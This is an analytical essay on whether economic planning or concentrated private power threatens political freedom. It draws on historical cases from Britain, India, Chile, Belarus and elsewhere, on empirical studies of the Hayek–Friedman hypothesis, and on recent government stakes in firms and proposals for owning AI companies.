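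In February 1947 the British government published an economic survey which said that democratic planning, unlike totalitarian planning, leaves people as free as possible to choose. By October, mines, farms and textile mills were so short of workers that the government issued the Control of Engagement Order. The order required most men aged 18 to 50 and women aged 18 to 40 to find jobs through a state labour exchange, which could direct them to essential work as a last resort. Hayek later cited the order in support of his warning about economic planning.

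The order fits Hayek's argument up to a point. Labour meant to leave people free to choose their work, but found within months that its plan needed workers it could not attract. But officials forced very few people into new jobs, and ministers dropped the order in 1950. Hayek had said that planners would have to choose between taking dictatorial powers and abandoning their plans, and Labour abandoned this part of its plan. It left office after losing the election of October 1951. The Conservatives sold most of the steel industry and ended rationing in 1954, but the coal mines and railways stayed in public hands for decades.

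Britain shows that a democracy can nationalise a good deal of its economy and later reverse the decision, but not what would happen if the state were the only employer, because a typesetter dismissed in 1949 could still apply to hundreds of private printers.

### India's licences and the Emergency

India planned for much longer. From 1951 a private firm needed a government licence to build a large factory, expand one or make a new product. From 1956 the government reserved much of heavy industry for itself, and in 1969 it nationalised the biggest banks. Officials could ruin an industrialist by refusing a licence. But most Indians worked on private farms or in small workshops that needed no licence, so the government did not control most people's livelihoods.

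In June 1975 a court found India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, guilty of breaking election law. Less than two weeks later she declared a state of emergency. Her government arrested over 100,000 people, censored the newspapers and postponed elections. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that prisoners could not challenge their detention.

The government's economic power made some of the coercion easier. During a mass sterilisation campaign, officials withheld pay from teachers and other public employees who refused the operation or did not persuade enough other people to have it. In Delhi, they made some housing plots conditional on sterilisation. Private employers and landlords would have had little reason to impose such conditions.

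Planning did not obviously cause the Emergency, though. Licensing had been in place for twenty-four years, and the immediate causes were the court's ruling and a large protest movement. Gandhi called an election in January 1977, probably expecting to win. In March voters removed her party from power, and she lost her own seat. The new government restored civil liberties but kept the licensing system, most of which survived until 1991. India had extensive economic controls for forty years and lost its political freedom for twenty-one months of that time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that partial planning leads steadily to full planning and then to tyranny.

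### High taxes in Sweden

Sweden, which critics of Hayek often cite, is evidence about high taxes rather than central planning. Public spending there passed 60 per cent of national income in the early 1980s, but private owners kept the great majority of industry. The political scientist Larry Diamond makes the same point about northern Europe's social democracies in *Political Freedom and Human Prosperity*. He adds that there has never been a socialist democracy, if socialism means a centrally planned economy that largely prohibits private property.

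Sweden once considered going further. In 1976 its main trade union federation backed the economist Rudolf Meidner's plan for union-run funds to gradually take over the large companies. The Social Democrats lost that year's election after governing almost continuously for more than four decades. They later introduced a much weaker version of the funds, which the centre-right government elected in 1991 abolished.

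### Markets without political freedom

Dictatorships with free markets show that markets are not enough to secure political freedom, but they do not refute Friedman, who claimed only that political freedom needs a market economy. General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Chile's elected government in 1973. His officials sold hundreds of state firms, freed prices and cut tariffs, while his soldiers and police killed about 3,000 people. The junta also formally dissolved all political parties, as Jacobin's *Neoliberal Economists Like Milton Friedman Cheered on Augusto Pinochet's Dictatorship* (2023) recounts. Hayek visited Chile in 1977, when he met Pinochet, and again in 1981. Caldwell and Montes report that he complained after both trips that the Western press had portrayed the economy unfairly.

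Military rulers gave up power in Argentina and Brazil in the 1980s and in Chile in 1990, though Chile's economy was much freer than the other two. This weakens the claim, made by some of Pinochet's defenders, that the free market led him to give up the presidency after he lost a referendum in 1988. Chile had also been a democracy for decades before the coup, so it had parties, judges and democratic habits to return to.

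Singapore has combined markets with one ruling party for much longer. Deliberately Considered (2011) pointed out that it ranked second in the world for economic freedom, while Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, called it only "partly free". Bahrain ranked tenth for economic freedom and was rated "not free". The market economies of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries also had governments that were undemocratic or only partly democratic by today's standards, according to Bruegel's *Are economic and political freedoms interrelated?*

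Singapore's rank also obscures the government's role in housing. About four-fifths of residents live in flats that a government agency built. In the 1997 election campaign, the ruling party promised to give districts that supported it priority for renovation. A country can have low taxes and free trade while most of its voters still depend on the government for housing.

### What an index of economic freedom measures

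Friedman wrote that he knew of "no example in time or place" of a politically free society without something like a free market. Gwartney and Lawson recall that an argument over this sentence led Friedman and his wife to co-host a conference on the subject. Economists now call the claim the Hayek–Friedman hypothesis. Most tests of it use an economic freedom score from either the Fraser Institute in Canada or the Heritage Foundation in the United States, both of which favour free markets.

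The Fraser index scores countries from 0 to 10 by averaging five areas, which *Political Regime Stability and Economic Freedom* (Saravia 2015) lists as the size of government, the legal system and property rights, sound money, freedom to trade abroad, and regulation. Including the legal system makes the index an awkward test of the hypothesis. Suppose two countries score 7 in the other four areas, but one has independent courts and scores 9 for its legal system, while the other has judges who obey the president and scores 3. Their overall scores are 7.4 and 6.2. The second country looks less economically free because its ruler controls the courts, which is part of what the researchers are trying to explain.

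Freedom House's civil liberties score takes account of the rule of law and the right to own property, which measures of economic freedom also include. Some of the correlation between economic and political freedom therefore comes from counting the same things twice.

The size-of-government area creates a different problem, because Sweden loses points for its taxes even though taxes leave people free to choose their employer. Dictatorships can score well by lowering tariffs and inflation. Saravia found that democracies scored more than a point higher than autocracies in 1980, 1985 and 1990, but less than 0.4 points higher from 1995 onwards.

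### Which democracies lasted

Lawson and Clark (2010), in *Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom*, looked for exceptions to Friedman's rule among up to 123 countries from 1970 onwards. They found relatively few cases of high political freedom without fairly high economic freedom, and fewer over time. They also traced the different paths of individual countries, including Israel, Venezuela, Chile, Taiwan and Singapore.

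To see what happens to the exceptions, Kapás and Czeglédi, in *Political and Economic Freedom, and the Social Orders*, sorted 130 countries into four groups for each period between 1970 and 2005 and recorded which group each country was in five years later. The political score runs from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free).

| Group | Average economic freedom (0–10) | Average political score (1–7) | Share politically free five years later |
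|---|---|---|---|
| Free politics, freer economy | 7.1 | 1.4 | 99% |
| Free politics, less free economy | 5.4 | 2.6 | 83% |
| Unfree politics, freer economy | 6.2 | 4.6 | 23% |
| Unfree politics, less free economy | 4.6 | 5.7 | 11% |

Democracies with less free economies lost their political freedom in about 17 per cent of the five-year periods, compared with 1 per cent for democracies with freer economies. India was in the riskier group throughout, and Ecuador, Turkey, Senegal and Argentina were in it nearly all the time. Sweden, Iceland and Italy also dropped into it briefly, probably because their governments intervened more in the economy, but none of the three came near to losing its democracy.

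The gap between 17 and 1 per cent exaggerates the effect of economic freedom. The second group was already less free politically, so a smaller decline was enough to take a country across the threshold. When Kapás and Czeglédi allowed for the starting score among countries in the first group, one extra point of economic freedom was associated with a chance of political decline about 6 percentage points lower, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the other countries, greater economic freedom did not make political improvement more likely. The difference between 23 and 11 per cent in the last two rows may simply mean that the third group needed a smaller improvement to cross the threshold.

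They also left out income, which matters a great deal. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Rich countries also tend to have freer economies, so what looks like an effect of economic freedom may be an effect of wealth. If free markets made these countries rich, then markets helped sustain democracy, but by a different route from the one Hayek described.

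A country that scores 5.4 is also far from centrally planned. It might have high tariffs, inflation and slow courts. The comparison suggests that democracies with badly run or heavily regulated economies are fragile, which is different from saying that planners become tyrants.

*The Hayek–Friedman hypothesis on the press* (Bjørnskov 2017) tested a narrower version with yearly figures from 1993 to 2011. Countries that became economically freer on the Heritage index tended to gain press freedom afterwards. Most of the association came from the opening of markets, so cutting taxes or public spending may do little for press freedom. *Economic Freedom and Democracy* (Burkhart 2000), a study of 82 countries, also found that democracy did not need "unbridled capitalism" and that the most democratic states balanced markets with social welfare.

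### Which freedom comes first

Two things can rise together for decades without either causing the other. In 2011 Russell Sobel and Christopher Coyne reported that democracy and economic freedom were cointegrated, meaning that each drifts over time with no fixed level to return to, but the two never drift far apart. That would suggest a lasting connection between them.

O'Reilly and Murphy (2025), in *Freedom from unit roots?*, repeated the test with more years of data, newer statistical methods and a fuller measure of democracy. Across all the countries together, neither economic nor political freedom drifted in the way required for the two to be cointegrated. A connection might still exist in some countries. The result removes one piece of evidence for the hypothesis but does not show that it is false.

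Murphy and O'Reilly (2026), in *Sequencing institutional development*, found that in 99 countries between 1975 and 2020, a country's past economic freedom did not help predict its democracy once its past democracy was known. They conclude that countries can become democratic without first building market institutions. This counts against the view that markets bring democracy, but Hayek's warning was about democracies losing their freedom. A test that combines gains and losses of democracy could miss an effect that appears only in the losses.

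Recent losses of democracy are not closely related to economic freedom either. Branilović and Rutar (2025), in *Neoliberalism and Globalization Are Not Undermining Democracy*, studied more than 140 countries from 1980 to 2022 and found that economic freedom had neither worsened nor softened the recent worldwide decline of democracy. In a shorter account of the work, they say that economic and political freedom probably influence each other.

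Democracy can plausibly lead to markets, too. Voters can remove a government that hands monopolies to its friends, and a free press can expose one. Susanna Lundström, cited by Kapás and Czeglédi, found that more democracy led to freer trade and lighter regulation in 58 developing countries. After 1989, Poland and Hungary held free elections before dismantling their planned economies. If democracy often produces markets, the two will appear together even if planning doesn't harm democracy.

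### State ownership itself

Because the usual indexes mix taxes, courts and tariffs, some economists have returned to the question of ownership. Reinarts, Benzecry and Smith (2023), in *You Have Nothing to Lose but Your Chains?*, argue that earlier results depend on how researchers define capitalism and political freedom. In the published version, Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith (2024) used data from V-Dem, a project in which experts score each country by year, and found no country that combined state ownership of the economy with political liberty for long. Belarus and Ukraine did so only briefly, while leaving communism.

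The same scores suggest that a dominant state employer is bad for scholars. Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith (2025), in *Socialism*, compared 180 countries, some from 1900 onwards. No country scored above 0.7 out of 1 for academic freedom in any year under what they call state socialism. But their category is broader than central planning. It includes Botswana in 1964 and 1965, when it was a British protectorate with hardly any industry.

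Belarus fits Hayek's argument well. Belarusians freely elected Alexander Lukashenko as president in 1994, when the state still owned most of the economy. He stopped most privatisation, replaced the elected parliament in 1996 and has ruled ever since. From 1999 his government moved most workers onto short-term contracts, so that managers could get rid of a protester by letting the contract run out.

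Ukraine sold off far more, and its politics stayed competitive. *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?* (Sinanoglu, Way and Levitsky, 2025) reports that when officials rigged the presidential election of 2004, private businesses paid for the protesters' tents, heaters and food. It describes a similar change in Kenya. African governments had long controlled bank lending, so a businessman who paid for an opposition party risked losing access to loans. After banks became freer in the 1990s, Kenyan entrepreneurs helped the opposition defeat the ruling party in 2002. This is close to Friedman's point that dissenters need patrons.

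Russia shows the risk of relying on private ownership alone. It privatised quickly, but in 2003 Vladimir Putin's government jailed Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, who had been funding opposition parties, and other business leaders did almost nothing in response. Elected leaders in Turkey and Hungary have since used tax demands and state contracts to take critical newspapers and broadcasters from their owners. Sinanoglu and colleagues conclude that private property helps democracy when courts can protect it from the government, but that further protection or deregulation helps only up to a point. They also report that almost all countries with heavy state control of the economy are authoritarian, but, as with the other comparisons, this does not show which came first.

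### Parties that ruled before they planned

In nearly every fully planned economy, dictatorship came before planning. The Bolsheviks closed Russia's elected assembly in January 1918, after losing the election to it, and began their first five-year plan ten years later. Mao and Fidel Castro won power by force and then took over the economy. Soviet troops occupied most of Eastern Europe before communist parties introduced planning there. More data from such countries would not show what planning does to a free country.

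Czechoslovakia between 1945 and 1948 perhaps came closest to planning its whole economy while it still had competing parties. Its government nationalised the banks, the mines and the large factories in 1945, and state firms soon employed most industrial workers. In 1946 the Communists won 38 per cent of the vote in a mostly free election and led a coalition, which adopted a two-year plan. In February 1948 the other parties resigned from the government over control of the police, not over the plan, and the Communists seized complete power. Dictatorship followed planning, as Hayek feared, but the Communists already controlled the police, had armed militias in the factories and could count on Stalin's support.

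Chile under Allende might have been another test. Its elected government was rapidly taking over industry, but it never had a majority in Congress, and Pinochet's coup overthrew it after three years. Nobody can know whether Allende would have left office after losing an election.

Since dictatorship came first in these countries, one could instead test whether dictatorships with a planned economy last longer than those without one. But in Eastern Europe, the governments may have lasted more because of the Soviet army than because they controlled jobs and flats. Soviet tanks crushed a revolt in Hungary in 1956 and ended reform in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and most of the region's governments fell within months after Moscow stopped protecting them in 1989.

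### Which reading survives

Britain and India both started to plan without ending up as tyrannies, so starting to plan does not inevitably lead to tyranny. There is no counterexample to the narrower claim that a fully planned economy always ends in tyranny, but this is weak support for it, because no free country has ever fully planned its economy and kept it that way. Poland's free politicians inherited a planned economy in 1989, but they were dismantling it.

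The more cautious reading is that planning usually leads to tyranny unless something prevents it. This is plausible but almost untested. Britain and India had safeguards that an observer could have named in advance, such as competing parties, private newspapers and elections that the government could lose. India's courts failed to restrain the government during the Emergency, but voters later removed it. Neither country planned its whole economy, though, so nobody knows whether those safeguards would hold in a country that did, where every newspaper would have to buy its paper from the state.

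The evidence best supports the weakest claim, that extensive state control makes the loss of political freedom more likely. Comparisons between countries would not establish this on their own, because wealth and reverse causation could explain much of the pattern. The claim is more convincing because particular cases match the mechanism. In the cases of Lukashenko's short contracts, African bank loans and the sterilisation campaign in Delhi, officials used their control of what people needed to make them obey. But these cases all come from economies that were only partly planned, or where planning had broken down, so they can't show how much greater the risk would be in a democracy that planned everything.

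## Whether private concentration carries the same danger

Many of the socialists Hayek was answering thought that private monopolies threatened democracy more than public ownership did. Benzecry and colleagues find this view in Oskar Lange, Abba Lerner, Evan Durbin, Harold Laski and several others.

### The socialists' case

Lange and Lerner thought hardly anybody likes competition in their own trade. Investors want to protect their capital, shopkeepers their customers and workers their jobs, so each group presses for rules that keep newcomers out. As more of them succeed, the free market disappears. Lange doubted that regulation could prevent this, because companies would use their wealth to lobby against it. "The best lobbyist becomes the most successful business leader," he wrote in 1937. Durbin thought Britain was already moving towards a monopoly capitalism that the state organised with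 the public's approval. Laski concluded that a country would have to give up either capitalism or democracy.

The argument has a gap, because if steel companies can capture a regulator, then steel managers, steelworkers and steel towns can capture a planning ministry. They will want protection whoever owns the plants. In the 1930s, the British social reformer William Beveridge expected interest groups to resist a planner who moved resources away from them. He said the central authority would have to be strong enough to overrule them, but Hayek feared a government that strong.

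Some of the socialists feared it too. Henry Dickinson wrote that planning by people who answered to nobody could become "the greatest tyranny that the world has ever seen", though he thought planners could avoid this by making freedom their aim. In 1937 Lange expected public ownership of key industries to lead straight to full socialism, but by 1944 he and Lerner wanted to keep some private enterprise because it "provides economically independent citizens" and so protects democracy. Milton Friedman made much the same argument in 1962.

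### Hayek's reply

Hayek answered in *The Road to Serfdom* that governments had created most monopolies. Monopolies appeared first in Germany and the United States, behind tariffs that kept out foreign competitors, and German governments had deliberately encouraged cartels. If modern technology made monopolies unavoidable, he argued, they should have appeared first in Britain, the oldest industrial economy. Durbin thought monopolies were inevitable, but his account of monopolies organised by the state fits Hayek's explanation better.

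Some industries tend towards monopoly on their own. Laying a second set of water pipes to every house would be wasteful, and a search engine improves as more people use it. Hayek accepted that some monopolies might be unavoidable, but he didn't think one authority should therefore run them all. He thought customers would be in a stronger position with separate monopolies in gas and electricity than with a single body that coordinated both.

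He also argued that a private employer's power is "never power over the whole life of a person". An employer usually can't cancel a worker's passport, for example.

Late in the book, Hayek named organised capital and organised labour as the main forces pushing Britain towards totalitarianism, because both wanted the state to protect their monopolies. He and Durbin therefore feared much the same alliance between business and government, but disagreed about whether public ownership would break it or strengthen it.

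### Could a company rule people as a planner could?

Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States, employs about 1.6 million people there, roughly one in a hundred American workers, so a cashier it fires can apply to many other employers. In a company town she would have much less choice. In the 1890s the Pullman company, which made railway carriages near Chicago, employed most of the people in its town and owned their houses. During a depression, it cut wages by about a quarter but left rents unchanged. Its workers went on strike, and federal troops helped to break the strike. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the houses. Pullman had many of a central planner's powers over its workers, but it relied on government troops and had to obey the courts.

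Private owners can also act together, as the Hollywood studios did with their blacklist. In 1960 white landowners in Fayette County, Tennessee, evicted Black tenant farmers who had registered to vote, and many shopkeepers refused to serve them. Together the owners could deprive these families of homes and supplies, even though no single person owned the county. The federal government sued the landowners, and in 1962 a court order forbade them to punish voters in this way.

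A few companies can also shut someone out if they control a service that everybody needs. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables. No court had convicted WikiLeaks of a crime, but it said it lost 95 per cent of its income. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to accept the payments again.

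The public usually has no direct way to remove a company's head. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of the shares but controls most of the votes, so the other shareholders can't dismiss him. A board that dismisses its chief executive may also fail to keep him out. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A government can still break up a company, as the American government did with Standard Oil in 1911, whereas a national planner has no such authority above it.

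Private ownership makes an employer less dangerous than a planner only while somebody else controls the courts and the army. The East India Company became a government itself. It began collecting taxes in Bengal in 1765, and by the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers. Its shareholders were private, but its rule was a tyranny because its Indian subjects could neither restrain nor replace it. Parliament in London ended that rule in 1858.

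### Planning inside companies

The British economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why companies exist if prices coordinate people so well. An employee usually moves to another department because a manager told him to, whether or not any price has changed. Each company is therefore a small planned economy surrounded by markets.

Coase's explanation was that using a market has its own costs. Suppose a carmaker can buy headlights for £50 each but spends another £4 on finding suppliers, writing contracts and settling disputes. If it can make them for £52, including the cost of managing the work, it will. But as it takes on more tasks, its managers make more mistakes. If that raises the cost to £55, it should go back to buying them. Companies that plan too much or too little have higher costs and lose business to competitors.

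Some socialists think the largest companies have already shown that planning works. Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski make this case in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Managers there came to choose what each store stocked and how much of it. Phillips and Rozworski contrast this with Sears, an American department-store chain whose head divided it into competing units. The units fought over money and advertising space, and the company went bankrupt in 2018. Sears had other troubles, but the case suggests that markets aren't always the best way to organise a large company.

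The usual reply is that Walmart buys and sells at outside prices. If carrying a crate on its own lorries costs £1.20 and independent hauliers charge £1, its managers know something is wrong. In 1962 the American economist Murray Rothbard extended Mises's argument to private companies. He argued that a company which absorbed every haulier would have no outside price to compare with its own, and that the problem would grow as it absorbed more industries.

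This reply is mostly right, but the example still has some force. Companies also calculate shadow prices for things they never sell. Oil refineries have used linear programming for decades to decide how to divide crude oil among their products, though they usually start from market prices for crude and petrol. Amazon is an even weaker example of planning, because independent sellers supply more than half the items sold in its shop and set their own prices. Walmart shows that one organisation can coordinate an enormous number of deliveries, which many early critics of planning would have doubted, but it doesn't show that an economy could do without prices from outside the plan.

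### How concentrated business has become

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' share of retail sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Shops with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982, but only about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the top four firms' share has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. The ten largest American companies now account for about 38 per cent of the stock market's value, double their share in 2010.

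These national figures can exaggerate how much choice people have lost. Suppose ten towns each have four independent shops of equal size, so any four of the forty shops have a tenth of all sales. If the same four chains replace the independents in every town, they have all the sales, but shoppers in each town still have four shops to choose from. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research finding that the spread of chains into new areas explains most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990. They also report that companies that invest heavily in information technology have gained more in sales than in employees, so a large share of sales need not mean a similar share of jobs.

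For politics, though, the number of owners may matter more than the number of shops. In the example, a dissident looking for a sponsor could once have asked forty owners and can now ask only four. A government that wants to deny her a sponsor also has only four owners to persuade.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways economic concentration could become political power. Large companies can afford more lobbying. Companies that run search engines, social media and AI systems can influence what people read. AI may also make education less rewarding, and people who learn less may take less part in politics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the last of these an open question.

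On lobbying, they cite a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that American policy followed the wishes of wealthy people and organised groups much more closely than those of average citizens. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reached a milder conclusion from the same data. They found that rich and middle-income Americans disagreed on only 185 of 1,779 proposals, and that the rich got their way on 53 per cent of those. Organised business may still do better than rich individuals, so this doesn't refute Lange's fear of lobbying, but the evidence falls far short of showing that monopolists control the state.

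### When the state becomes a shareholder

Public and private power have become harder to separate since 2025. In August of that year Intel announced that the American government would pay $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of its shares. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid. The government gets no board seat and has agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions, so the shares give it very little formal control. But two weeks before the deal, President Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, which suggests that the government's influence didn't depend on its shares.

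Trump has much more formal power over U.S. Steel. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, it accepted a "golden share", which carries special powers regardless of its value. The Associated Press's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in U.S. Steel buyout* (2025) reports that Trump can appoint a director and that federal agencies will hold the share's powers under later presidents. According to Newsio (2025), the holder can block U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters and, until 2035, from closing or selling most plants. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the first use of this power that September. U.S. Steel had planned to stop processing steel at Granite City, Illinois, while still paying the workers, but dropped the plan after the commerce secretary objected.

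A veto like this can save jobs, but it also gives workers a reason to stay on good terms with the president. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations* (2025) reports that the steelworkers' union said at the time of the deal that it knew little about important parts of the agreement. The veto can also reduce a president's support, because voters may blame him for any closure he allows. *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* (Noah, 2026) argues that it put Trump in a difficult position. Noah also reports that in September 2026 the Republican House of Representatives condemned socialism for requiring a concentration of power that leads to dictatorship.

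By December 2026 the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, notes that no agency publishes an official list. These stakes are a tiny part of the American economy and nowhere near central planning. But officials can reward friends more easily when nobody can see the terms, and a later government will inherit the same tools. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives are already considering how to use the stakes for their own aims.

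The Chinese state may not need a large stake in a private company to have power over it. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and, according to Reuters, appointed one of its three directors. Most large private firms also have a Communist Party committee. Jack Ma, the Alibaba founder who had predicted that data would make planning possible, criticised financial regulators in October 2020. Within two weeks, officials had stopped what would have been the largest initial public offering in history, that of his payments company, Ant Group. Ma then stayed out of public view for almost three months. Although he was one of China's richest people, he could not protect himself, because no court or rival party would restrain the officials.

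### Who should own AI companies

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how private concentration could turn into state control. In this scenario, governments competing with rivals abroad give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use this advantage to buy up other industries, such as energy and logistics, and then become partners of the security services. Eventually they could cripple a firm or even a country by denying it access to AI. Carvalho considers this outcome catastrophic but unlikely, since it requires that competitors be unable to catch up cheaply. He recommends strong competition policy to prevent it.

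Many current proposals would instead give the government a share of the companies. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Moon reports that Altman suggested the leading companies each give 5 per cent of their equity to American public funds (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Ackerman wants full public ownership because he thinks the technology is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, 2026). In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer rejects both government ownership and central management.

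These proposals would shift very different amounts of power.

| Arrangement | What the government gains | What others keep |
|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | Profits and a vote mostly promised to the board | Management |
| U.S. Steel golden share | A director and vetoes over closures | Ownership and daily management |
| ByteDance stake | One director in three at a subsidiary | Almost all the profits |
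| Fund with 5 per cent of AI companies | Profits, and votes if the law allows | Management |
| Full nationalisation of AI companies | Ownership and control | Whatever independence the law protects |

A fund that only collected profits would give the public some income without letting officials run the companies, but the government would still have a reason to protect those profits. If the companies were worth $3 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $150 billion, and a competition law that cut their value by a fifth would cost the fund $30 billion. Norway reduces this problem by having its oil fund invest only abroad, so the fund can't reward or punish Norwegian firms by buying or selling their shares. Norway also publishes the fund's holdings.

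Full nationalisation would transfer power over AI from private owners to the state, which already commands the police and the army. This would be especially dangerous if AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse a ruler's orders. Leaving a few private companies in control is also risky, because they might gain similar power without facing an election.

### Institutions that might keep power divided

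A single government may pressure all the competing owners. In 2025 Trump issued orders against several American law firms, restricting their access to government buildings and threatening their clients' federal contracts. Nine firms made deals with the administration, promising about $940 million in free legal work. Four others sued, and federal judges struck down the orders against them. Competition didn't stop most of the firms from giving in, but it left a few that could refuse, and independent courts protected those that did.

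Courts have also restrained presidents who wanted to control industry. In April 1952 Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman less than two months later. Courts are less useful when a company agrees to what the government wants, because the company has no reason to sue. The lawsuit by Intel's shareholders is therefore important, as they argue that the government had no right to demand shares in return for grants. Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, thinks public stakes can be useful for defence but wants Congress to set clear rules against favouritism and conflicts of interest.

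Unions can resist a private employer or a state that owns nearly everything. Solidarity, an independent union founded in Poland's planned economy in 1980, soon had about ten million members. In December 1981 Poland's rulers imposed martial law and arrested Solidarity's leaders, and they later banned the union. It survived underground and won the partly free election of 1989. But a union may side with its employer against everybody else, as Hayek feared, if both gain from keeping competitors out.

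An opposition that wins local office gets a budget and jobs that the national government doesn't directly control. Ekrem İmamoğlu won the Istanbul mayoralty from Turkey's ruling party in 2019 and became the president's strongest rival. But the national government still controlled the police, and a court jailed him in March 2025 on the day his party was choosing him as its presidential candidate. Local power can also protect local tyrants, as in Fayette County, where Black voters needed the federal government's help against their own neighbours.

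Market socialism could divide power among separate public boards. Yugoslavia tried something like this from the 1950s. Workers' councils had a say in running firms, which sold much of their output in markets, but the Communists allowed no rival party and Tito led the country until his death in 1980. Separate boards can't protect a dissenter if the same party can dismiss all their members. Different bodies, such as regional councils, co-operatives and parliament, would need to appoint the members, for terms that ministers couldn't cut short. The boards would also need money that no single authority could withhold. If one ministry supplied all the new capital, it could refuse to fund any board that hired the government's critics.
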